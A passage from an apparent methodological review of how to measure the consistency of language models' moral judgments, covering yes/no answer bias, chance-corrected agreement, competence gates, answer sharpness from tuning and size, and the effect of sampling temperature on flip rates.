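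Elkins and Chun suggest that the models react to words such as "rob" without processing the "not". Such a model would still be judging the action, unlike one that gives a fixed reply. The pooled figures cannot separate the two explanations, since many of the 14 actions, such as planting evidence or cheating in an exam, are ones a model might well reject. Adding plainly good actions would help. Asked whether someone should, and then should not, pull a child out of a pond, a model would agree both times if it skipped "not", but disagree both times if its reply were fixed.

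With either explanation, the jump from 24% to 77% is poor evidence of a changed moral view or of an effect of size. In the 23-model audit, the rank correlation between size and swing was −0.26, which is compatible with no relationship (p = 0.36). The relationship was somewhat stronger in the 16-model audit, where size accounted for about a quarter of the variation (p = 0.05). Even this relationship could arise because the smallest models are the most likely to answer "disagree".

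Another measure adds the two agreement rates and subtracts 1, so a coherent model scores 0. But a model that answers at random also scores 0, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. American commercial models scored −0.08 as a group, which looks close to coherent. On the robbery dilemma, however, they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2%, for a score of −0.58.

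### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

A model that often answers "no" could favor rejecting proposals, the word "no" itself, or the last permitted answer in the list, which is often "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten commercial models in 23 configurations with questions designed to separate these tendencies. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, and the whole study used about 1.35 million calls.

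The basic unit is a pair of questions, "Do you approve of X?" and "Do you oppose X?". Let *a* be the probability that the answer favours X when the question says "approve", and *b* the same probability when it says "oppose". Two quantities follow:

stance = *a* + *b* − 1

pull = *a* − *b*

| Respondent | *a* | *b* | Stance | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours X under both questions | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
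| Rejects X under both questions | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always says "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Combining the two questions in this way cancels any preference for one reply out of the stance. A model that always says "no" is therefore correctly measured as having no view. A model that guesses at random also gets a neutral stance, so the stance cannot distinguish guessing from an evenly balanced judgment.

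The pull is the same quantity as the audits' agreement measure, so the small models' −0.54 is a pull towards "disagree". The audits' prompt always listed "agree" before "disagree", so the pull may have been towards the word itself or towards the last option in the list.

Huang separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position by also reversing the order of the permitted answers. A pull towards the word "no" has the same sign in both orders, while a pull towards the last option changes sign. Half the sum of the two measured pulls therefore gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of position. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, the pull was −0.91 with "yes" listed first and about −0.48 with "no" listed first. The word accounts for −0.70 of the first figure and the position for −0.21. Some of this model's replies could not be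 decoded, so the direction of the pull is more certain than the exact values.

Changing the order of the options doesn't remove a preference for one verdict, because "no" still means rejection in either position. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied the assignment and order of the letters. Any remaining preference is for affirming or denying. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning had a pull of only −0.08 on ordinary yes/no questions but a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, so an ordinary yes/no test would have missed that preference. One possible reason is that a preference for affirming can cancel an aversion to the word "yes".

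The preference may be specific to the wording of the questions. When Huang replaced the whole question instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose", the preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that include zero.

The models' profiles did not follow the order of size or release date. The panel contains no open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so it cannot settle what happened in the audits, but it shows that large commercial models also tend to give fixed answers. A reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens moved Sonnet 4.5's pull from −0.91 to −0.22, so comparing a small model without reasoning to a large one with it could make the effect of reasoning look like an effect of size.

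Huang also removed the answer codes and let models state their decisions in their own words, then used separate judge models to classify the replies. About 97.5% of some 23,000 replies committed to a course of action, and judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas with the stances from numerical ratings. Free text is a promising remedy for large models, but a very small model may not state a decision clearly enough for a judge to classify.

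### Correcting for chance agreement

Studies that already have their data can correct for guessing and for many fixed-answer habits with Cohen's kappa, a statistic designed for agreement between two human raters. Here the two raters are the same model under two variants:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often a model's answers would match if they had the same overall proportions but no connection to the dilemmas. Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time, regardless of the dilemma. Two of its answers are both A with probability 0.81 and both B with probability 0.01, so they match 82% of the time. The expected agreement is also 82%, so kappa is 0. If a model instead chooses between A and B at random with equal probability, its answers match 50% of the time, and kappa is again 0.

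The flip rate would be 50% for the evenly split model and 18% for the one that usually answers A. Kappa would be 0 for both, because neither model's answers depend on the dilemmas.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all the correct answers are the same. For example, a model might take two tests of 100 dilemmas and change its answer 4 times on each, twice in each direction.

| Answers under both variants | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Different | Flip rate | Kappa |
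|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 48 | 48 | 4 | 4% | 0.92 |
| Test of mostly wrong actions | 2 | 94 | 4 | 4% | 0.48 |

The model is equally stable on both tests, but on the second it could have reached 92% agreement by answering "no" almost every time, so its kappa there is low. If every action in the test is plainly wrong and the model answers correctly every time, observed and expected agreement are both 1 and kappa is undefined. This is a practical problem for moral benchmarks that consist mainly of misdeeds.

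Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, is less sensitive to lopsided answers. In the 16-model audit, the human coders agreed on 87% of replies when they judged whether reasoning matched decision, which gave a kappa of 0.70 and an AC1 of 0.85. The higher figure is reasonable for coders who have plainly read the replies. For language models, however, AC1 brings back the original problem of high scores for models that ignore the content. With two options, its expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of A answers. The model that says A 90% of the time regardless of content has an expected agreement of 18% and an AC1 of 0.78.

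The better remedy is to change the test so that it includes as many plainly right actions as plainly wrong ones and varies which letter or word goes with each. The answers then vary enough for kappa to be meaningful, and a model gains no advantage by always giving the same answer.

### Competence gates

A competence gate admits a model to the analysis only if it correctly answers clear-cut moral questions, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian. This is meant to exclude models whose flip rates reflect a failure to understand the questions.

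The gate must not let through a model that always gives the same answer. If the correct answer to every item is "no", a model that always says "no" passes with a perfect score. One solution is to ask each item in two opposite forms and give credit only when both answers are right. A fixed answer then scores 0%, random guessing scores about 25%, and a model that answers based on the questions' content should score close to 100%.

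Checking whether replies follow the required format does not reliably identify models that answer at random or always give the same answer. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* excluded three of its 26 models because fewer than 80% of their replies followed the format. It kept OLMo-3 7B, which followed the format every time, although a single fixed reply would produce the same scores. It excluded Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which followed the format 2% of the time, but that rate reveals little about the model's ability to judge a dilemma.

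Existing dilemmas can sometimes serve as a rough screen for models that answer at random. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 640 versions of a problem in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. When the groups differ in size, its utility score runs from 0 for a model that always saves the smaller group to 1 for one that always saves the larger. Random choices score about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is a warning sign. It isn't proof of guessing, because a model could also score near 0.5 by following a moral rule that ignores how many people are in each group.

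The main objection to gates is that they remove small models, which are the most likely to fail them. If only the larger models remain, the range of sizes may be too narrow to show a trend. The large open models in Moore and colleagues' study, for example, differed in size by only about a factor of two. A gate can also hide a real effect if the abilities to read the question and to ignore its framing appear over the same range of sizes.

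Any fixed pass mark can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model must answer at least 90 of 100 independent items correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 85% passes about one time in ten, while one with 95% accuracy passes about 99 times in a hundred. Reading ability that improves steadily with size would then seem to appear at one particular size, and that size would depend on the pass mark.

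Researchers can reduce both problems by keeping every model and plotting its accuracy on the clear-cut items next to its flip rate. Readers can then see whether the flip rate keeps falling among models that already answer those items almost perfectly. If it falls only while accuracy is rising, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the models are reading the questions better or becoming less sensitive to framing.

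A model can do well on a screening test of easy questions and still default to one answer letter when the questions are hard, so researchers need to run the option swaps on the dilemmas themselves. In Zhou and colleagues' low-ambiguity scenarios, Llama-3-8b kept its choice of action in 86% to 97% of cases, depending on the type of swap, which suggests that it would do well on many screening tests. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, it kept its choice in only 33% of text swaps, well below the 50% expected from random choice.

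## Sharper answer distributions without more attention to content

A language model that reads every question can still become more consistent without judging the dilemmas any better, simply by giving its favoured answer more reliably. The argument has three steps:

1. Larger and more heavily tuned models often put most of their probability on one answer.
2. When researchers sample answers, that concentration alone lowers the flip rate wherever the variants favour the same option.
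3. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model responds more closely to the moral content of a question.

The effect of concentration follows from the logistic formula, but whether larger and more heavily tuned models have sharper answer distributions has to be measured. The evidence that they do is stronger for tuning than for size.

### Answer entropy and model size

The clearest evidence that size has an effect comes from a single model family. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) measured answer entropy in Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on questions with known answers. When the 72B model was right, its entropy clustered near zero. Entropy in the 0.5B and 1.5B models was spread much more widely and looked similar for right and wrong answers.

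However, the larger models remained less certain when they were wrong. A uniform increase in sharpness would also make a model more certain of its wrong answers, so part of this trend probably reflects knowledge. In the logistic formula, knowing an answer gives a model a stronger lean, and a strong lean produces low entropy at any sharpness, so entropy alone can't distinguish a stronger lean from greater sharpness.

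Across model families, a larger model often doesn't have a sharper answer distribution than a smaller one. Of the four models compared in *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), Qwen3-4B had the lowest entropy on almost every benchmark, lower than a 7B Qwen2.5 model and an 8B Llama 3.1 model. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 1B model trained on a larger model's output was less confident than a 0.6B Qwen model on all four mathematics tests, although its accuracy was 10.9 percentage points higher. Models of similar size can also differ widely. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B was completely certain of its answer in about 90% of cases, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B were completely certain in only 20% to 30%.

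The best evidence on moral questions comes from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), which tested 22 models on ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice survey. Sauter and Schirmer counted a model as undecided on a dilemma if it chose the rule-breaking action between 40% and 60% of the time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were undecided on 17.0% of dilemmas, those with 10 to 100 billion on 5.6%, and those with more than 100 billion on 6.5%.

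This pattern may not be an effect of size, because each of the two larger groups contains only two models and the small group mixes old models with new ones. Small models trained on less than 5 trillion tokens of text, such as Qwen1.5-7B, were undecided on 27.5% of dilemmas. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained on more than 36 trillion, were undecided on 6.5%, the same share as two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters. Comparing only the older small models with the DeepSeek models would make the difference look like an effect of size.

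### Answer entropy and tuning

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The tuned versions had gone through instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies), to which developers often add preference tuning. Entropy was lower after tuning in all nine comparisons.

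The next table shows the three comparisons in which accuracy hardly changed. MMLU tests a broad range of academic and professional knowledge, and ARC-Easy tests school science. Entropy is scaled from 0 to 1 whatever the number of options. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model and test | Accuracy, base → tuned | Entropy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
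|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4 → 21.3 points |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2 → 22.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.188 → 0.173 | 8.0 → 8.5 points |

The first two rows are close to pure sharpening. The models became far more certain but answered no more questions correctly, so their confidence far exceeded their accuracy. These are not moral questions, but the logistic formula doesn't depend on the subject, so sharpening should also lower sampled flip rates on moral questions. The Llama row shows that tuning doesn't always have a large effect.

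Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared tuning and size directly. They used the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a reply:

branching factor = exp(*H* / *N*)

where *H* is the entropy of the whole reply, calculated with natural logarithms, and *N* is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means that the model has no real choice at any point. Tuning typically reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its value in the base model, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

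The researchers then varied tuning, size (8B or 13B against 70B), model generation and prompt complexity one at a time among Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and averaged the resulting changes. On every task, tuning accounted for close to 80% or more of the four factors' combined effect.

One of their other experiments gives a more even result. The models reasoned in writing about science and mathematics questions from MMLU, at a temperature of 0.6, and had these branching factors:

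| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Tuned model | 1.31 | 1.28 |

At the lower temperature, tuning and a roughly ninefold increase in size each lowered the branching factor by just 0.03 to 0.04, because the temperature had already removed most of the variation. Overall, tuning seems to matter more than size, although the direct comparison covers one developer's models and measures the wording of replies rather than moral verdicts. A model can begin every reply the same way and still split its answers between two actions.

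Yang and colleagues also tested why tuning has this effect. They let the 70B base model write replies, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, they inserted a single word from the tuned 8B model. The branching factor of the rest of the reply fell. A few conventional words such as "Sure" may be enough to make a base model continue in a predictable way that it had already learned. If so, much of the sharpness in a tuned model's wording could come from style.

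The tuning stage that sharpens answers most can differ between model sizes. In the 7B version of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages, training on example replies lowered the branching factor by 42.3%, and the preference tuning that followed lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, preference tuning had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for training on example replies. A researcher who attributes a tuned model's sharpness to preference tuning may therefore be attributing to it the effect of an earlier stage.

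*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) measured the entropy of models' answers before any reasoning. On a test of common sense, entropy averaged 0.59 for distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, and 0.14 for instruction-tuned models. Yet Yang and colleagues found that distilled reasoning models had a lower branching factor than instruction-tuned ones. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things, since a model's initial answer can be uncertain even when the reasoning it then writes is predictable. For moral consistency, the relevant entropy is that of the final verdict, measured under the same conditions as the flips.

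### Confidence and prompt robustness in ProSA

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, gave an influential early account of how a model's confidence relates to flips in its answers. They put each question to eight open models through twelve prompt templates. For every pair of templates, they recorded whether one answer was right and the other wrong, and averaged the results over pairs and questions. Their score is a pairwise flip rate for correctness, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

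They also measured three models' confidence on a commonsense test, as the average probability of the model's most likely answer. Each model's results were steadiest on the questions it answered most confidently. They concluded that prompt sensitivity essentially reflects confidence.

This correlation supports the sharpening argument less than it appears to, because the models always gave their most likely answer. Multiplying every log-odds by the same positive number therefore changes no answers, so a uniform increase in sharpness could not have lowered the score. The correlation must come from differences between questions in how far the model was from switching answers, relative to how much the templates shifted its log-odds. ProSA therefore supports the claim that flips concentrate on questions where a model is nearly undecided, as van Nuenen also found for moral dilemmas. It doesn't show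 that a sharper model flips less often than a diffuse one, and Zhuo and colleagues warn against comparing confidence between models.

Their results on size are also mixed. They describe larger models as more robust, and Llama 3 70B was the steadiest of the eight. But three Qwen1.5 models had similar scores, although the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were among the steadiest. On a programming test, GPT-4o was less steady than Llama 3 8B (0.15 versus 0.10, where lower is steadier), although it solved far more of the problems.

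In a further experiment, adding worked examples to the prompt made all four Qwen1.5 models steadier, and the first example helped most. On the commonsense test, models from 7B to 110B started with similar sensitivity, but the larger ones became steadier than the smaller ones as Zhuo and colleagues added examples. Whether a study finds an effect of size could therefore depend on how many examples its prompts contain.

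### Fewer flips without better moral judgment

*Consistency Is Not Validity* shows how far consistency can rise while a model's size stays the same. Researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemma 4 4B, a small tuned model, write eight competing arguments about each dilemma in a set taken from classic novels. The model then judged its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winners. The researchers tested the model before and after this training. They also tested the untrained version with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or to discourage the failure under test.

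| Share of cases | Before training | After training | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when options are reversed, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Verdict flips when options are reversed, clear-cut dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

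Training more than halved the flips on ambiguous dilemmas, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The gain in consistency didn't carry over to another ordering task, in which the model judged pairs of human-written arguments. Reversing the pair changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

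The four random examples reduced flips on the ambiguous dilemmas more than training did, although they are unlikely to have taught the model to judge moral questions better. A study that used only ambiguous dilemmas would therefore have recorded an improvement, even though the model got worse on the clear-cut ones. Flips on the clear-cut dilemmas rose from 1.2% to 4.4%, and the model labeled 103 of 587 cases irresolvable, up from 5.

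The figures for framing are less certain than the others because the model scored its own replies. A separate 31B judge scored 54.3% of replies as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6% afterwards. Both judges' scores showed an increase, but the rates differed. The 31B judge did not score the replies with examples, so the 81.4% figure is unconfirmed. The framing test also used examples from a different collection than the dilemmas did, so no single prompt produced both the low flip rate and the high acceptance of framing.

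These results show that consistency and moral judgment don't always improve together, but they don't prove that sharpening was the reason. Each verdict was sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the fall from 14.3% to 6.6% could reflect sharper answers, less influence from the order of options, or both. The share of evasive replies to requests for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, which fits with sharpening but isn't a measure of it.

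The same research compares the 4B and 31B Gemma models as judges of human-written arguments. The larger judge had no consistent preference on 10.7% of pairs, meaning that it flipped or declared a tie, against 33.5% for the smaller. On the remaining pairs, the larger judge agreed with human ratings 80.4% of the time and the smaller one 78.5%. These accuracy figures understate the larger judge's advantage because they leave out the pairs on which each judge was inconsistent or tied. Over all pairs, the larger judge consistently chose the argument that people preferred about 72% of the time, and the smaller one about 52%. The larger judge's extra consistency was therefore useful, whether it came from reading the arguments better or from sharpening preferences that were already mostly correct.

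### Changes that move human judgment

Testing for content sensitivity requires a positive control, meaning a change that should alter the answer. Sauter and Schirmer's Contextual MoralChoice dataset is the most direct attempt to supply such changes for moral dilemmas.

The researchers started from 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas and wrote up to three variations of each. The consequentialist variation states the benefit of breaking a rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. The emotional variation describes the suffering vividly. The relational variation replaces a stranger with someone close to the decision-maker, so that anonymous hostages become family members. The researchers sampled 60 answers per dilemma, spread over the six MoralChoice question forms, and measured how the share of answers that favoured breaking the rule changed.

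Almost all the models moved towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, so they are not simply repeating a fixed verdict. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the consequentialist variation raised support for breaking the rule by 8.3 points, the emotional one by 10.5 and the relational one by 12.2.

An appendix breaks the shifts down by size, using the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations:

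| Model size | Number of models | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 11 | 10.8 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 to 100 billion | 2 | 12.1 points | 9.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 11.7 points | 9.2 points | 10.7 points |

The remaining seven models are commercial, and their sizes are undisclosed. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that both decisiveness and sensitivity to context emerge with scale. If that is right, it counts against the idea that larger models only have sharper answer distributions, because the larger models here were undecided less often and also responded more to relationships.

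But four models can't establish a trend, and the newer small models suggest that a model can be as decisive as the large ones without responding as strongly to who is affected. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were undecided as rarely as the two DeepSeek models, yet the relational change moved them by an average of only 4.8 points, less than half as far as it moved the DeepSeek models. Tuning can have a similar effect. Three of the models share a pretrained Mistral 7B base, and the two that were undecided less often, Zephyr and OpenHermes, reversed their verdicts more often when the context changed.

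An average shift also may not show whether a model responds to the right dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the changes that shifted people's answers most also shifted each model's answers most. For OpenHermes, the correlations with human shifts were 0.52, 0.61 and 0.18 for the three kinds of variation. For GPT-5.1, a much newer commercial model, they were 0.06, 0.11 and 0.03. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 is compatible with chance, so most of the models' results are inconclusive. Still, there is no sign that the strongest models' shifts follow human shifts most closely.

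Some of the variations are also more clearly morally relevant than others. Sauter and Schirmer designed them to keep the physical consequences the same, so the consequentialist and emotional versions mostly change what the reader notices. *Framing Matters* treats vivid narration as a framing that a consistent model should ignore, while *Contextual MoralChoice* treats it as a context to which people respond. Both descriptions are accurate, but changing the answer counts against a model under the first and in its favor under the second. The relational variation is a better positive control because it changes a fact about who is affected, although strict impartialists would dispute that this fact is morally relevant.

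Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no matching set of irrelevant changes. Their results therefore show how much relevant context changes a model's answers, but not whether it changes them more than rewording does.

### Comparing variance between wordings with variance between dilemmas

If researchers have access to a model's probabilities, they can remove sharpness from the measurement. Let ℓᵢᵥ be the log-odds for dilemma *i* under variant *v*:

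ℓᵢᵥ = *s*(λᵢ + δᵢᵥ) / *T*

The variance of these log-odds across the variants of one dilemma reflects the wording. The variance of the dilemmas' average log-odds reflects how differently the model treats different dilemmas. The ratio of the two is

*R* = meanᵢ[varᵥ(ℓᵢᵥ)] / varᵢ(ℓ̄ᵢ)

where ℓ̄ᵢ is the average for dilemma *i* over its variants. The numerator and the denominator both contain the factor (*s*/*T*)², so sharpness and temperature cancel. A ratio of 0.1 means that the variance due to wording is one tenth of the variance between dilemmas.

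Three imaginary models each answer four dilemmas with leans of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Each dilemma has two variants, one that raises the lean and one that lowers it by the same amount.

| Model | Sharpness | Framing shift | Sampled flip rate | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ±0.5 | 33% | 0.10 |
| B | 4 | ±0.5 | 6% | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | ±0.25 | 31% | 0.025 |

B is far more consistent than A or C by flip rate, but A and B are equally sensitive to wording by the ratio, and C is the least sensitive. Halving the influence of wording lowered the flip rate by 2 percentage points, while quadrupling the sharpness lowered it by 27.

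A model also cannot score well on this ratio by ignoring the question. If it treats all dilemmas alike, the variance between dilemmas is almost zero, so *R* becomes very large or undefined.

The main practical obstacle is that many commercial services hide the probabilities. Researchers can estimate log-odds from repeated answers, but if a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, the estimate is infinite. A common correction adds half a count to each option, which turns ten matching answers into log-odds of about 3.0, whether the true value is 4 or 10. This hides most of the framing shift in a sharp model. The correct ratio for both A and B is 0.10, but with ten samples per variant, A's estimate would be about 0.2, because sampling noise inflates it, and B's would be about 0.03. This bias favours the sharper model, which is the confound the ratio is meant to remove. More samples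 reduce the bias but don't eliminate it for dilemmas on which a model is nearly certain.

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the model writes it. The probability of the last token is then a poor measure of how often a new attempt would end differently, so researchers have to sample whole replies even if they can see every token's probability.

The ratio also depends on the choice of dilemmas, since a set with more extreme cases has more variance between items and a lower *R*. Comparisons are fair only if all models answer the same set. Variance between dilemmas shows that a model distinguishes them, but not necessarily for moral reasons. A model that reacts only to words such as "kill" could have a low *R*.

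### Comparing relevant changes with irrelevant ones

Changing the facts of a dilemma tests that last possibility directly, and it needs only sampled answers. Let *p* be the probability of option A in the original dilemma, *q* the probability after an irrelevant rewording, and *r* the probability after a change that should reverse the answer. Subtracting the flip rate for the irrelevant change from the flip rate for the relevant one gives

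(*p* + *r* − 2*pr*) − (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*) = (1 − 2*p*)(*r* − *q*)

In the next table, the last two models have a lean of −1 on the original dilemma, −0.75 after the rewording, and 2 after the relevant change.

| Respondent | Flips, irrelevant change | Flips, relevant change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
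| Sharpness 1 | 42% | 68% | 26 points |
| Sharpness 4 | 6% | 98% | 92 points |

The difference identifies a model that is consistent only because nothing changes its answers. But it doesn't remove the effect of sharpness, as the last two rows show, so a researcher who wants to know whether content has more influence relative to wording still needs the log-odds. The best design uses the difference to check that relevant facts can change the verdict, and the variance ratio to check that a lower flip rate isn't due to sharpness alone.

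The relevant change also has to be large to be detected. A typical shift in Contextual MoralChoice is about 10 points, which adds only 1 point to the resampling baseline. If a model chooses an action 0% of the time, a relevant change could considerably reduce its tendency to reject the action and still leave the observed rate at 0%. Changes that should plainly reverse the answer are easier to detect, but they are also easier to judge and so less informative about ambiguous dilemmas. Relevant changes also tend to alter more text than irrelevant ones, so researchers should match the number of words changed.

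### Sharpness as real consistency for users

The opposing view is that the right measure is the raw flip rate at the settings people actually use, because sharpness affects the consistency of the answers they get. People see one sampled answer rather than the model's log-odds, and if two people with the same dilemma get the same advice, the model has treated like cases alike. For an organisation that uses a model to make decisions, a flip rate of 6% is better than one of 33%, whatever the cause. On this view, a correction for sharpness is useful only to researchers.

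The objection is correct about reliability. A developer who wants to know how often users will get conflicting answers should measure exactly that. But the objection doesn't support the claim that larger models have more stable moral views, because lowering the temperature would make a small model just as reliable, and nobody would say that its views had become more stable.

Sharpness also has drawbacks for users. If two wordings of a dilemma fall on opposite sides of the boundary, a sharp model gives each user a firm answer and repeats it when asked again, so neither can tell that the wording decided it. A more diffuse model would sometimes contradict itself, which would reveal the uncertainty. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people were within 20 points of an even split on 60% of the dilemmas, while the Claude 4.5 and GPT models were that close on at most 20%. Someone who asks one of these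 models about a question that divides people will usually get the same side every time.

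## Temperature, sample counts and other decoding choices

Studies that compare models usually set the same temperature for all of them. This does not remove any difference in sharpness between them, because answers depend on the ratio of sharpness to temperature.

### One temperature for two models

Suppose two models differ only in sharpness. On 80% of a benchmark's dilemmas, a rewording lowers both models' lean from 1.0 to 0.5, which leaves the favoured answer unchanged. On the other 20%, it lowers the lean from 0.3 to −0.3, which reverses the favoured answer.

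| Measurement | Sharpness 1 | Sharpness 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate at temperature 1 | 46% | 24% |
| Flip rate at temperature 0.4 | 32% | 19% |
| Flip rate at temperature 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Flip rate minus resampling baseline, temperature 1 | 1.4 points | 6.6 points |

If the sharper model is also the larger one, the flip rate measured at temperature 1 roughly halves with size. At temperature 0, both models flip on the 20% of dilemmas where the favoured answer changes, so the trend disappears. Subtracting the resampling baseline from the flip rate at temperature 1 reverses the trend, making the larger model look more sensitive to wording. The rewording shifts both models' leans equally in every row, so these trends come entirely from the choice of temperature and score.

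One remedy is to tune each model's temperature until all the models change their answers equally often when a prompt is repeated. Here that would mean setting the sharper model's temperature to 4, where it also changes its answer 46% of the time. But a model can also be consistent because it strongly favors one answer, and raising its temperature to remove that consistency would erase a real difference. Very high temperatures also make longer replies incoherent, and many providers cap the setting.

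Temperature 0 avoids these problems and removes any uniform difference in sharpness, but the answers then show only whether the lean changes sign, not how far it moves.

### Conflicting temperature comparisons

Studies that compared temperatures directly reached different conclusions. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun tested 16 models at temperature 0.7 and seven of them also at temperature 0. The difference in endorsement between framings was 0.13 larger at temperature 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. They rely only on the direction of this change, because the comparison used an older analysis that pooled the replies differently. They conclude that the instability is structural and that sampling partly hides it by averaging over different replies.

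*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the temperature had almost no effect. The benchmark has about 225 short scenarios, each with two legitimate options that express different cultural values, such as obedience and personal autonomy. Eleven models answered at temperature 0 and again at the temperature their vendor recommended. No model's overall share of choices changed significantly on either of the two value scales, and the models kept nearly the same rank order, with a correlation of 0.93.

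In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two responses by other models to each of 29 tasks. At temperature 1, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the most common one, compared with 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share fell from 13.9% to 7.9%.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different quantities. The next table uses the model with a sharpness of 1 from the example above, but its more likely answer is now B instead of A in half of the dilemmas. This doesn't change any of the flip rates.

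| Quantity | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0 | Closest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two answers to the same prompt | 40% | 0% | Yagubyan |
| Flip rate between variants | 42% | 20% | None of the three |
| Average swing in the probability of A | 0.15 | 0.20 | Elkins and Chun |
| Overall share of A answers | 50% | 50% | Didenko and colleagues |

Lowering the temperature removes random disagreement between samples. It also enlarges the swing on dilemmas where the favoured answer changes, because the model switches from always giving one answer to always giving another. The overall share of each answer across dilemmas can still stay the same if swings in opposite directions cancel out.

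The actual shares in GYROval were not evenly balanced, so some movement would have been possible. Perhaps the models were already decisive at the recommended temperatures. The test also had little statistical power. It used 112 scenarios per scale, and Didenko and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000. They describe temperature as a benign factor, which is reasonable for ranking models by their average choices but doesn't extend to flip rates.

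At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent judgements across trials on 7 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency at this setting to small variations in how the provider runs the model. But the main protocol randomised the order of the two responses between trials, so the prompts were not identical. A deterministic judge that always chose the first response would choose each response about half the time, and GPT-4.1-mini did split evenly on one of the 7 tasks.

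Yagubyan also ran more trials at temperature 1 (50) than at temperature 0 (10). Small samples are more likely to be lopsided, so a judge that flips a fair coin will depart from its own most common verdict in about 44% of 50 trials but only 38% of 10. Part of the fall therefore comes from the smaller sample, though probably a small part.

### The statistical objection to temperature zero

Didenko and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main results but report an objection from Miller, who has written on statistical error in model evaluations. Miller warns that lowering the temperature can bias the average or move randomness from the answers to the questions, where repeated sampling can no longer reduce it.

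The quoted figures are easy to reproduce. Suppose a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a set of questions. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. A researcher who uses temperature 0 therefore needs three times as many questions to match the precision of averaging many samples per question.

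If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above one half, so setting the temperature to 0 raises the average score to 3/4 without any change in the model.

At temperature 0, a model's answer to each moral dilemma either flips or doesn't, so a benchmark with 14 dilemmas, like Elkins and Chun's, gives a coarse estimate for any single model. Whether that estimate is too high or too low depends on how many of the dilemmas the model happens to be almost evenly split on.

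### Resampling baselines in a study of Reddit dilemmas

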